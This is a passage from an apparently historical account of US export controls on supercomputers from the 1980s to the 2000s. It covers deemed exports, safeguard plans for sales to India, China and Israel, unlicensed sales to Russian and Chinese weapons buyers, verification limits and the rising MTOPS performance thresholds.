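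The critic was Howard Greyber, a Defense Department physicist who thought the society should have polled its members before opposing the restrictions. He wanted to bar Soviet-bloc scientists from hands-on use and was alarmed that the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev had asked for a satellite link to an American supercomputer. But he thought it acceptable for an American to run a particularly interesting Soviet calculation in basic research. The State Department papers had presented this kind of indirect access as the most permissive of the three options.

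### Foreign users at the weapons laboratories

Foreigners' use of computers became an issue again in the late 1990s, at the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In 1999 the Cox Committee, a select committee of the House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox, criticised the way these laboratories let foreigners, particularly Chinese citizens, use their computers. It based much of its criticism on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

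The committee said that foreign nationals' use of the laboratories' fast computers, including over the internet, should generally count as a deemed export. Commerce officials could not recall any of the weapons laboratories applying for a deemed export licence or asking how to calculate a computer's rating in MTOPS, a unit the laboratories did not use to rate their machines. At one national laboratory, foreigners used a computer that was modest by Energy Department standards but well above the licensing threshold, and nobody had obtained a licence.

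These findings showed that the laboratories were not applying the export rules to their foreign users, but did not by themselves show that the laboratories had broken the law. A scientist who runs a program and takes away the results has not necessarily received the computer's design or the source code of anyone else's software. The laboratories might have sent Commerce no applications because they had considered the rule and concluded that it did not cover such use. But the committee thought that the managers of the laboratories' computers did not understand the rule, and the managers' difficulty with MTOPS ratings supports that view.

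The committee wanted to limit Chinese visitors to the computing power that exporters could send to China, especially for military uses. Goldstein had made a similar argument in 1985 when he spoke of the "irony" of letting Soviet scientists use computers that the United States would not sell them. Using a computer is comparable to buying one if the concern is what a person can calculate, but a buyer keeps the machine, while a visitor loses access when the visit ends or the host closes the account.

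Five universities worked with the laboratories on the simulation of nuclear weapons, and hundreds of their students and staff could also use the laboratories' computers. Up to half of these users were foreign nationals. The committee said that some might have links to foreign intelligence services, though this suspicion was not evidence of misuse. Its stronger argument was that the laboratories could not show that nobody was using the machines for weapons work without an effective check on the programs that Chinese users ran.

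David Nokes, who administered the network at Los Alamos, acknowledged the risk, saying that a knowledgeable user with a valid account could exploit weaknesses in any operating system. He listed remedies that included restricting the networks to American students and tightening physical security at universities. In November 1998, before the committee reported, the energy secretary ordered a task force to review foreigners' use of the computers and report within six months.

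### Deemed exports and the foreign national review

The Commerce Department restated the deemed export rule in 2004, when it loosened the limits for computer technology. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Computer Technology and Software Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004) covers releases of technology or source code and does not mention running a program. The rule exempted permanent residents and certain people protected under immigration law, such as refugees. For a person with two nationalities, the most recent citizenship counted.

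The controls applied to technology and software for developing, producing or using computers above 28,000 MTOPS. Technology for "using" a computer meant information that helped someone to use it, so a detailed technical manual might have been covered even when a session on the computer was not. The new rule let American organisations release technology for computers up to 75,000 MTOPS to citizens of Tier 3 countries without an individual licence. For many of these people, including Chinese citizens, the organisation first had to request a "foreign national review".

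The table applies the rule to a Chinese engineer working for an American company on a temporary visa, except in the last row.

| What the company does | Position under the 2004 rule |
|---|---|
| Shows the engineer the design of a 20,000-MTOPS computer | Below the control level |
| Shows the engineer the design of a 60,000-MTOPS computer | Allowed without a licence after a foreign national review |
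| Shows the engineer the design of a 100,000-MTOPS computer | Needs a licence |
| Lets the engineer run a program on a 100,000-MTOPS computer, without releasing controlled technology or source code | Outside the definition of a deemed export |
| Shows the 100,000-MTOPS design to a Chinese citizen who is a permanent US resident | Not a deemed export |

To request a review, the company sent the bureau information about the person. The company could not release anything until the bureau officially notified it. The bureau and the other agencies had about as long for this review as for the first stages of an ordinary licence review, so companies did not necessarily save much time. However, the bureau lifted the conditions on their existing licences for any technology that became eligible.

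The 2004 limits were stricter for knowledge than for hardware. Without an individual licence, exporters could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, but could share technology with citizens of those countries only for computers of up to 75,000 MTOPS. Companies asked the bureau to bring the two limits closer together, but it refused because Wassenaar Arrangement members treated computer technology as more sensitive than the computers themselves. Someone who understood a computer's design might help to build more of them.

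The deemed export rule therefore did only part of what officials had wanted in 1985. It restricted what foreigners could learn about making supercomputers but did not stop them from using one for military calculations. The bureau noted that other Wassenaar members generally had no such controls, except for classified material, and American companies had complained of the burden.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) abolished the foreign national review on 20 September 2016, in a rule that also raised the performance limits for computers and their technology. Companies could then use the licence exceptions without first sending the government an employee's details. They still needed a licence for technology outside the exceptions.

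## Checking compliance: licensed machines, unlicensed sales and inspections

The best-known failures of the American computer controls came to light in 1997, when American machines turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and with a Chinese military buyer. The sellers had shipped them without a licence, so nobody had signed a safeguard plan for them. Licensed sales, such as the one to India's weather service, are a better test of the plans because the buyer accepted conditions that someone was supposed to enforce. There are few signs of misuse in these sales, but American officials did little to look for it.

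### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. President Reagan had promised in 1985 to sell the country high technology, but the two governments then spent a year in deadlock over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India thought both demands infringed its sovereignty. The negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 and kept its terms secret, but observers widely believed Washington had dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

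India could bargain because it had also shown interest in a Japanese machine. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, but the United States soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

American officials had more success in limiting the hardware. India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi, which says the government dedicated it to the nation on 25 March 1989.

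Although Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990) opposes further sales to India, Israel and Brazil, it describes the weather service's computer as a "single-user, single-use" machine. The service ran one program on one kind of data, so an auditor could readily have spotted anything else.

It is less clear who did the auditing. *Fray over Cray*, an Indian magazine article (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), describes the computer as under direct American security until 1994. That is hard to reconcile with the reports that Washington had given up American operators and surprise inspections. Both accounts could be right if Americans guarded the machine or monitored its use without running it. The date may reflect the American rule of February 1994 that released some foreign buyers from their conditions, although Martin and Raghuram do not make that connection.

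The safeguards faced at least one known test. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who tried to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the story to Auerbach as evidence that the safeguards worked. They had an interest in saying so, but the story is more credible because the Indian press had presented the refusal as a grievance against American "highhandedness". It shows that people with military work wanted the machine and that an open request failed, but not whether anyone succeeded by disguising a request.

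There is no known breach at the centre. However, a later report, Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, calls the installed machine an XMP-216, which by Cray's numbering would have had two processors and four times the memory. Ahmed may have made a mistake, or the centre may have upgraded the computer, which would normally have required American permission.

### India's own computers

The controls also gave India a reason to build its own machines. By the time India gave up on getting a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, its engineers had built the PARAM by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. A PARAM cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. Its buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two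 research institutes in Russia.

The comparison probably overstated the PARAM's performance, because a computer of that type reaches its full speed only on problems that programmers can divide among many processors. The US Energy Department gave a lower estimate, rating the PARAM series at about 2,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. India had refused to let the department's officials test a PARAM.

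Indian engineers made a more practical comparison by adapting some of the weather centre's Cray programs to run on three Indian computers. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version and by then worked for the company that sold Crays, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, who directed the organisation that made the PARAM, replied that the program had been designed for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the benchmarks.

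Another of the three, the Flosolver, came from the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore. The government asked the laboratory to build one as a standby for the weather centre's Cray, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). The head of the Flosolver team claimed the machine matched the Cray's computing power for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million.

In 1996 India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre was planning to buy an American Cray even though it had built its own supercomputer. The head of its computer division explained that the Indian machines would need modification for some high-speed work. But India could use them for work that American conditions prohibited on Crays. The centre and a defence laboratory had developed their machines because the United States had blocked the use of Crays in space and nuclear research.

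According to Johnston, advocates of strict controls argued that the long delay over the second Cray had postponed secret Indian work on nuclear weapons. They also said that Cray had not lost a market to foreign competitors, because India had been forced to develop what it could not buy. The first claim is hard to test without knowing what Indian weapon designers would have done with the machine. The second leaves out foreign sales of India's PARAM, although Martin and Raghuram count only four machines sold outside India between 1991 and 1996, out of 30 in total.

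Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute in 1996, according to U.S. officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). The sale was probably unlicensed, since GAO found that all 19 high-performance computers exported to India between January 1996 and September 1997 were sold without individual licences.

### Sales to China's weather service and to Israel

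In 1992 Cray proposed to sell a $2 million supercomputer to China's State Meteorological Administration. The State and Commerce Departments supported the sale, but the Pentagon tried to block it (Los Angeles Times, December 1992). Defense officials argued that China could use the machine for research on nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-submarine warfare.

A plan limiting the machine to a single use, like the one India had accepted, would have suited a weather service. It is uncertain what conditions American officials set for the Chinese machine or who was to enforce them. Under the American rules in early 1995, officials were to refuse most supercomputer applications for China and attach safeguards to any licence they granted. Cray would probably have handled day-to-day supervision, since China did not agree to American verification visits until 1998. There is no known breach involving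 the weather service, but the U.S. government would have had little chance of discovering one.

China was also building its own computers, the Galaxy and Dawning series, with American technology. GAO estimated their performance at about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a Galaxy of 13,000 MTOPS, but American officials could not confirm that it existed. No particular export refusal appears to have prompted the Chinese programme, so it is weaker evidence than India's that controls push buyers to build substitutes.

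The Technion, Hebrew University and the Weizmann Institute, all in Israel, wanted American supercomputers in the late 1980s. The Technion offered to let American officials inspect its computer at any time without notice, according to JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel*. India had rejected this as one of the conditions for its own purchase, but the offer did not immediately secure the Technion a licence.

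According to the article in the Wisconsin Academy Review, such inspections would fail at a university, where the many users included some who worked on missiles or nuclear weapons, or with people who did. For example, a physicist at Hebrew University could legitimately study nuclear fusion with the same codes that a hydrogen bomb designer needs.

The same difficulty arose in Brazil, where IBM wanted to sell equipment to Embraer, an aircraft manufacturer that was also involved in missile work and could have used the same airflow programs for both. Brazil already had an IBM supercomputer under a security plan, but that machine too had only one use, processing seismic data for oil exploration. According to the article, the Embraer sale was worth $400,000, so sending inspectors to Brazil several times a year would soon have cost taxpayers more than IBM earned.

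The United States approved supercomputer sales to Israel despite objections within the government. Five agencies argued for months over a Cray for a network of Israeli universities before the National Security Council approved it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. In October 1995 experts from five agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to Israel's Ministry of Defense because the machine was going to a secret site, but officials later approved the sale. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, a Cray official said the computer would do "crypto-analytics", the making and breaking of codes, and the U.S. Defense Department provided money for the purchase.

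It is unclear who was supposed to monitor either Israeli machine, and there is no known breach. An inspection plan would have been of little use at a site that inspectors could not enter, and in that case the United States was presumably relying on its relations with Israel. Israel had less reason than India to develop a substitute because it got the American computers.

### Why the lack of known breaches proves little

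According to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, Cray had exported about 100 supercomputers to developed countries and NATO allies by 1990, each with a security plan. Detecting even a few violations would have given some idea of how often users broke the rules, but GAO found in 1998 that the U.S. government had made only limited efforts to check whether buyers were following their licence conditions.

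Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computer remotely. They considered monitoring safeguard plans to be ultimately the exporter's responsibility. Many of the plans' conditions, including the logs and the right to inspect, were meant to help the government discover misuse, but it was not using them.

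The exporter's staff might still have noticed a violation, and buyers may have complied because they thought someone might check. The refusal at the Indian weather centre suggests that some buyers took their promises seriously. But it is impossible to tell from the record whether buyers obeyed a plan or broke it without anyone noticing.

A licensed computer could also end up being used for weapons work. Johnston cites a 1994 GAO report on computers that the United States approved for export to Iraq in 1988 and that Iraqis may later have used to design nuclear weapons. It is not clear that a safeguard plan covered those computers, so the case is better evidence of poor licensing decisions than of a failed safeguard plan.

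### Computers at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories

In 1996 Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) was trying to buy American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories. Hewlett-Packard applied for a licence to sell it a Convex SPP-2000, and IBM applied for a similar one. The Convex could reach 35,000 MTOPS, at least ten times as fast as any machine then available in Russia, according to a GAO finding cited in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Russian officials argued they needed the computers to keep their warheads safe and reliable under a ban on nuclear tests, but American critics feared Russia would use them to design new warheads. The Clinton administration refused both applications.

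The licensing system had worked as intended because the exporters had named their customer and officials had recognised it. But in February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry, Minatom, had obtained several American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray Research in 1996, had sold them without a licence. The computers were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

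Press reports put the computers' performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, according to Johnston. At that speed, the 1996 rule allowed unlicensed sales only to civilian customers. GAO calculated that the laboratory could combine the computers into a cluster of 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, which would have exceeded even the civilian limit of 7,000.

Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told the company the computers were for environmental science. He admitted to "serious judgmental errors" and said the company had been naive not to realise who the customer was. The buyer had used the name All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, another name for Chelyabinsk-70. Chris Blumenthal, the company's director of customer transactions, said the company had not known the machines were going to Minatom.

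Silicon Graphics could easily have learned about the institute's nuclear weapons work. A Commerce Department handbook published in 1995 to acquaint exporters with Russian military facilities listed the institute as a designer of nuclear weapons, and the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. McCracken's account does not establish whether the company screened the sale carelessly or deliberately avoided the truth. The Justice Department was investigating the company by January 1998. Later that year, Silicon Graphics refused to meet GAO's staff while a criminal investigation was under way.

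The case against IBM moved faster. GAO refers to 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory was Arzamas-16, where one of Goodman's Russian co-authors worked. On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that IBM's subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. had pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law. It received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, $500,000 per count.

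### A Sun computer for a Chinese military buyer

Another unlicensed sale went through a Hong Kong reseller of computers made by the American company Sun Microsystems. On 26 December 1996 the reseller, Automated Systems Ltd., agreed to supply a high-performance machine to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, the machine was resold to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute in Hunan Province, where it arrived in March 1997.

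In June, the reseller told Sun it had understood the Changsha institute to be an educational body. Frank Deliberti, the Commerce Department's deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the buyer and passed what he learned to Sun. Sun then began trying to get the computer back.

The Chinese trade ministry at first denied that the institute had military connections. It later told the embassy that the institute did not exist and that the end-use statements were fictitious. It said the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to China's commission for defence science and industry. The ministry also claimed that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. It declined to help recover the machine and described its role as resolving a misunderstanding between two private parties.

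Sun recovered the computer, which was back in the United States on 6 November 1997, but the buyer had possessed it for about eight months, long enough to run many calculations. The Commerce Department had not finished its investigation when the Cox Committee described the case in 1999.

### Why these sales were failures to identify the buyer

None of these machines had a safeguard plan, because no exporter had applied for a licence. In the Silicon Graphics case, the exporter treated a weapons laboratory as a civilian research institute. Password rules, logs and inspections could not have prevented that mistake, because they applied only to sales that officials knew about.

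| Buyer | Computer | Licence | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's weather centre, 1989 | Cray X-MP/14 | Granted, with safeguards | Staff turned away military users; no known breach |
| China's weather service, proposed in 1992 | Cray worth $2 million | Conditions uncertain | No known breach |
| Israel's Ministry of Defense, after October 1995 | Cray of 2,625 MTOPS | Granted after experts had voted against it | No known breach |
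| Russia's Minatom, 1996 | Convex SPP-2000, up to 35,000 MTOPS | Refused | No sale |
| Chelyabinsk-70, revealed in February 1997 | Silicon Graphics machines, about 4,500 MTOPS | None | Criminal investigation |
| Arzamas-16 | 17 computers from an IBM subsidiary | None | Guilty plea and $8.5 million fine |
| Chinese military buyer, March 1997 | Sun high-performance computer | Apparently none | Returned in November 1997 |

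The 1996 reform made such mistakes more likely because it left exporters to decide whether a third-tier customer was civilian or military. Gary Milhollin, who had welcomed the collapse of the second Indian sale, called this a "dishonor system", in which a company profited by not looking closely at its customer. Exporters sometimes had a reasonable defence. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military customers in some countries, particularly China, and that only the government had some of it. Commerce had published warning signs and offered to research doubtful customers, but a company would ask for help only if it was already suspicious.

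The reform also made violations harder to prove. Before it, an exporter needed an individual licence for every destination except Japan, so a missing licence was enough to show that a shipment was illegal. After it, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was involved in military or weapons work. The law counted deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but proving this still required evidence of what the company's staff were thinking.

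Officials now reviewed far fewer sales. Commerce approved 395 licence applications for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, according to GAO, while exports grew rapidly. Almost 96% of the machines exported over two years were shipped without a licence. Companies had to report these sales every quarter, but some listed a distributor as the end user or gave the end use as "resale". One company's contracts required resellers to identify the final customer, which suggests that better records were possible.

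Unlicensed sales to weapons facilities had also occurred under the stricter rules. New World Transtechnology, a Texas company, illegally exported computers to a nuclear equipment factory in China in August 1992. It pleaded guilty in December 1996 and paid a criminal fine of $10,000, which was small compared with IBM's. A dishonest exporter could ignore a licence requirement at any time. The 1996 reform added the risk that a careless exporter could send a computer to the wrong customer without any officials having examined the sale.

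### The notification law of 1997

Congress responded in sections 1211 to 1215 of the defence authorisation act for 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. The main sponsors were Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat. As Johnston summarises them, the provisions had four parts:

- An exporter had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
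- Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had ten days to review the sale, and an objection from any of them meant that the exporter needed a licence.
- The president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before changing the 2,000-MTOPS limit, and 120 days' notice before changing the list of Tier 3 countries.
- Commerce had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3, unless the secretary explained in detail why it had not done so.

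The ten-day review addressed the failure at Chelyabinsk-70, because Energy Department staff would probably have recognised the institute's name even if the exporter did not. The review also meant that most civilian sales did not need a full licence application.

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, called the proposal an "unacceptable limit" on the president's authority over foreign policy and threatened a veto, though the White House later withdrew the threat. Mitchell Wallerstein, a senior Defense Department official, argued that it would reduce the government's flexibility to both protect national security and avoid damaging the computer industry. Computer companies also opposed the new restrictions.

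Industry and its critics both attacked the draft rules that Commerce issued in January 1998 to carry out the verification requirement. Under the draft, foreign buyers would have reported on their own computer use, apparently with no penalty for failing to do so. Industry officials called this unenforceable because it imposed duties on companies outside the United States. Milhollin complained that Commerce was treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods", as if the buyer only had to send in a card. The two sides wanted opposite remedies, but both had reason to doubt that self-reporting would expose a dishonest buyer.

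A Defense Department study of November 1998 found weaknesses in the notification procedure. When the department had no information about a buyer, it assumed the buyer was legitimate. A foreign company could appoint an American firm to submit the notice, and that firm might know nothing about how the computer would really be used. According to the study, ten days was also too short to establish whether the information was accurate and complete.

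Buyers could also get around the procedure by upgrading machines, because each added processor could be too slow on its own to require notice. According to press reports in June 1997, cited by Johnston, China had obtained hundreds of machines above 2,000 MTOPS by buying computers of about 1,900 MTOPS and adding boards. When GAO asked American agencies about such violations, they provided no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine. The extent of such upgrades remains uncertain.

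### What a post-shipment verification could establish

In a post-shipment verification, American officials usually visited the place where an exporter had sent a computer. Finding the machine there gave some assurance that nobody had diverted it, and officials had reason to investigate if it was missing. In the Sun case, a visit to the original buyer would presumably have found no computer.

Such visits were rare before the 1997 law. Embassy officials carried out 20 verifications of digital computers in three calendar years, GAO found, and special teams from Commerce headquarters made another 19 visits to high-performance computer sites during 1997. American companies exported 220 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. Even if all 39 checks had been of those machines, which is unlikely, they would have covered only 18% of them.

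The officials who made the visits also could not establish what a computer was being used for. They had no special training in computers, and experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what a machine was really doing. An expert could examine the data inside it, but that would be costly and intrusive. A visit could therefore have revealed that the Sun computer had been diverted, but probably not that an institute allowed to have the machine was using it for weapons calculations.

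Some governments objected to American officials inspecting computers on their territory. Britain, Germany and France did not permit it, but they carried out the checks themselves and gave the United States the results. This was practical with allies whose export authorities the United States trusted, but less useful where the government itself might want to hide how the computer was used.

### China's limits on inspections

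China had resisted American verification visits since the early 1980s on sovereignty grounds. In January 1998 the Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee complained that no supercomputer exported to China had been checked before licensing or verified after shipment. Roger Majak, the head of the Bureau of Export Administration, conceded that month that the bureau was "not satisfied with the access" it had in China.

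In June 1998 China agreed to allow verifications. The Cox Committee found that the conditions made the agreement almost worthless:

- China did not regard American requests as binding and could decide whether and when to allow a visit.
- A Chinese ministry would conduct the verification, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation.
- China would allow no check more than six months after the computer arrived.

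A buyer could therefore keep a computer at the approved site for six months and then move it without fear of a visit. Iain Baird, a Commerce Department official, described the arrangement more favourably, saying that the Chinese trade ministry carried out the checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. Both accounts could be true if China normally invited the attaché, but an invitation is weaker than a right to attend. The administration told the committee that China would object to publication of the agreement's terms, so outsiders could not judge the dispute.

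The agreement covered few of the computers that concerned Congress. It did not apply to machines shipped before 26 June 1998, and Commerce said that most later sales did not meet its terms either, because they were unlicensed exports to civilian customers who had no end-use certificate from the Chinese government. By 12 November 1998 the two governments had completed one verification under the agreement, and another was pending. In the first nine months of 1998, American companies had notified Commerce of plans to export 434 high-performance computers to China.

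William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, said that a new regulation would direct exporters to seek Chinese end-use certificates, which would make more computers eligible for checks. China was willing to issue them, but the office responsible reportedly had a staff of five. Reinsch also defended the wider policy, rejecting the view that China was an enemy. He said that exports supported American jobs and engagement with Beijing, and that the government still refused sales that posed significant security risks. The Chinese government said in 1997 that it had bought the computers through normal trade for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and other research, and had kept to its agreements.

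The Cox Committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that there was little information about how China used the American machines. It based its concern about those machines largely on China's military aims, the computers' capabilities and the kinds of organisation that bought them. Its evidence showed that misuse was possible and that the United States had no effective way to detect it, but the committee did not identify any specific weapons calculation run on an American computer.

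The committee considered technical alternatives to inspection, including one proposed in a 1996 study by RAND, an American research institute. Exporters would attach an active tag that monitored the item and sent information back to the United States, without China having to invite inspectors. But RAND thought the method was practical only for physically large systems, such as a group of machine tools or a turbine engine, so it would have suited a Cray better than the smaller computers that made up most of the trade by 1998.

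## Why the performance thresholds kept rising

In 1991 the United States treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By 2002 an exporter could send a machine almost a thousand times as fast to most customers in China without an individual licence. Officials justified raising the thresholds mainly by pointing to progress in computing. Government auditors objected that nobody had worked out what a foreign military could do with the faster machines.

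### The limits from 1991 to 2006

The Commerce Department's first proposed definition of a supercomputer, in December 1988, set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations a second. Goodman and colleagues note that this was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. In January 1990 Commerce proposed replacing it with three thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 million operations a second, each with different safeguards. It put off a final rule while the United States and Japan revised their agreement, and in 1991 the two governments settled on 195 MTOPS. One MTOPS roughly equaled a million floating-point operations a second, so the new threshold was still close to the speed of a Cray-1.

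Accounts differ on whether the next threshold was 1,500 or 2,000 MTOPS. In September 1993 an American interdepartmental committee on export promotion proposed raising the limit to 2,000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the United States adopted that figure on its own, and Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. According to Goodman and colleagues, American negotiators failed to get 2,000 and agreed on 1,500 in December 1993, and Commerce wrote that number into the regulations in February 1994. GAO also gives 1,500 as the level before the 1996 reform. The American limit was therefore almost certainly 1,500, and 2,000 was the figure the government had wanted.

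The table compares each limit with a processor or computer in ordinary commercial use at about the same time. The limits from 1999 to 2002 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who give both 30,000 and 33,000 as the Tier 2 limit for early 2000.

| Date | Limit | Ordinary processor or computer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Intel 386 chip: about 6 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Workstation with a DEC Alpha chip: 172 MTOPS (1995 figure) |
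| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | Fastest widely sold servers: about 4,800 MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | Tier 3: 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers | Apple Power Mac G4: MTOPS rating uncertain |
| February 2000 (announced) | Tier 2: 30,000 or 33,000 MTOPS. Tier 3: 20,000 for civilian buyers | Pentium multiprocessor: about 3,800 MTOPS |
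| August 2000 (announced) | Tier 2: 45,000 MTOPS. Tier 3: 28,000 | Pentium multiprocessor: about 3,800 MTOPS |
| January 2001 (announced) | Tier 2 merges with Tier 1. Tier 3: 85,000 MTOPS | Intel Itanium chip: 6,500 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 MTOPS | Server with 32 Itanium chips: about 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), under a new formula | New desktop computer in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS |

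Some of these comparisons are rough. The Pentium figure comes from a claim that the 958-MTOPS Cray used to design the F-22 fighter was about a quarter as powerful as the Pentium machine. The figure for the Itanium server looks high, because the CTP formula would rate 32 chips of 6,500 MTOPS at only about 157,600 MTOPS. Officials may have been allowing for a faster version of the chip.

Apple's Power Mac G4 became the best-known example of an ordinary computer affected by the controls, because Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. Apple claimed that it could perform more than a billion floating-point operations a second, but the controls used a different measure, MTOPS. In late 1999, an exporter had to notify Commerce before sending a G4 to China or India if it exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. A sale to a civilian buyer needed a licence only if the computer exceeded 7,000 MTOPS or an American agency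 objected.

For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, doubling about every 15 months. An increase announced on 1 February 2000 did not take effect until 14 August because of Congress's notice period, and the Clinton administration announced the next one 16 days later. Congress then shortened the notice period to 60 days, and the increase announced in January 2002 took effect two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2003 update described the change as a rise from 28,000 to 190,000, presumably because the entry in the control list had lagged behind the limit for licence-free exports.

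### Faster chips for the mass market

By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match or exceed a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s, such as the Cray Y-MP. Goodman and colleagues attribute this to faster clocks, chips that carried out several instructions per clock cycle, and better use of fast memory close to the processor.

The cost of developing chips then led supercomputer makers to combine processors made for ordinary computers. A new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to recover the money. Cray built its T3D from the Alpha chips that Digital Equipment (DEC) used in workstations, and IBM built its SP2 from the processors in its own RS6000 workstations. Engineers in Russia, China and India could buy many of these chips too, though they usually got them later and with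 less technical help from the manufacturer.

The government had faced a milder version of this problem in January 1985, when it lifted export controls on the IBM PC-XT because nobody could keep track of millions of small machines from manufacturers all over the world. In the 1990s, machines with many processors also became hard to track. Workstation companies began to sell servers in which several processors shared one memory, and their performance rose about a hundredfold in three years. Banks and other businesses bought these servers for ordinary data processing. Dealers sold many of them, so the manufacturer might not know who the final customer was.

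The supercomputer rules now covered companies that had never considered themselves supercomputer makers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was building workstations that exceeded it.

### Machines that customers could enlarge

The new servers were also easy to upgrade. An owner could switch the machine off, insert more processor boards and restart it, usually without changing any programs. Owners of Cray's CS6400 could add boards without switching it off. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge and $1.2 million for one with 18 processors. A buyer could start with the small version, which was below the limit, and add processors later.

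Cray and Silicon Graphics told Goodman and colleagues that they still knew where nearly all their machines were but could not be sure how many processors each one contained. Manufacturers had relied on their service engineers to notice what customers were doing, and a customer who could install a board without an engineer avoided that check. Export officials could therefore rely on the rating in a licence application only for the computer as it left the factory.

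Nobody established how often buyers upgraded their computers, so the argument for a higher limit relied on how easy an upgrade would be and on the assumption that a determined buyer would make one.

### Clusters joined by ordinary networks

A buyer could also connect separate computers. By 1995 anyone could download free software such as Parallel Virtual Machine, which divided a problem among workstations on an office network and collected the results. Every part of such a cluster was an ordinary product. Goodman and colleagues concluded that most clusters were impossible to control, because a cluster is no easier to control than its most controllable component. The CTP formula did not provide a rating for a cluster as a whole.

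But a cluster was not as useful as a supercomputer with the same number of processors. Its network carried data at a tenth or a hundredth of the speed of the connections inside a supercomputer, and with longer delays. This mattered little in image analysis or in tracing rays of light through a scene, where each computer could work alone for a long time, but a great deal in weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results because each part of the map depends on its neighbours. In most of the tests that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, clusters of 8 to 12 workstations gave reasonable gains in speed, and few larger clusters gave much more.

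In one simulated comparison, a cluster of 256 workstations beat a 16-processor Cray C90 at modelling the movement of chemicals in the air over Los Angeles, but only with a very fast network, a file system designed for parallel work and unusually efficient message-passing software.

For these reasons Goodman and colleagues based the minimum level for controls on shared-memory servers rather than clusters, since the servers could handle a wider range of problems. They also warned that the distinction between a network of computers and a parallel supercomputer was blurring. By 2006 the American government was citing Chinese clusters on the Top500 list, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, as a reason to relax its limit.

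### The Stanford study of 1995

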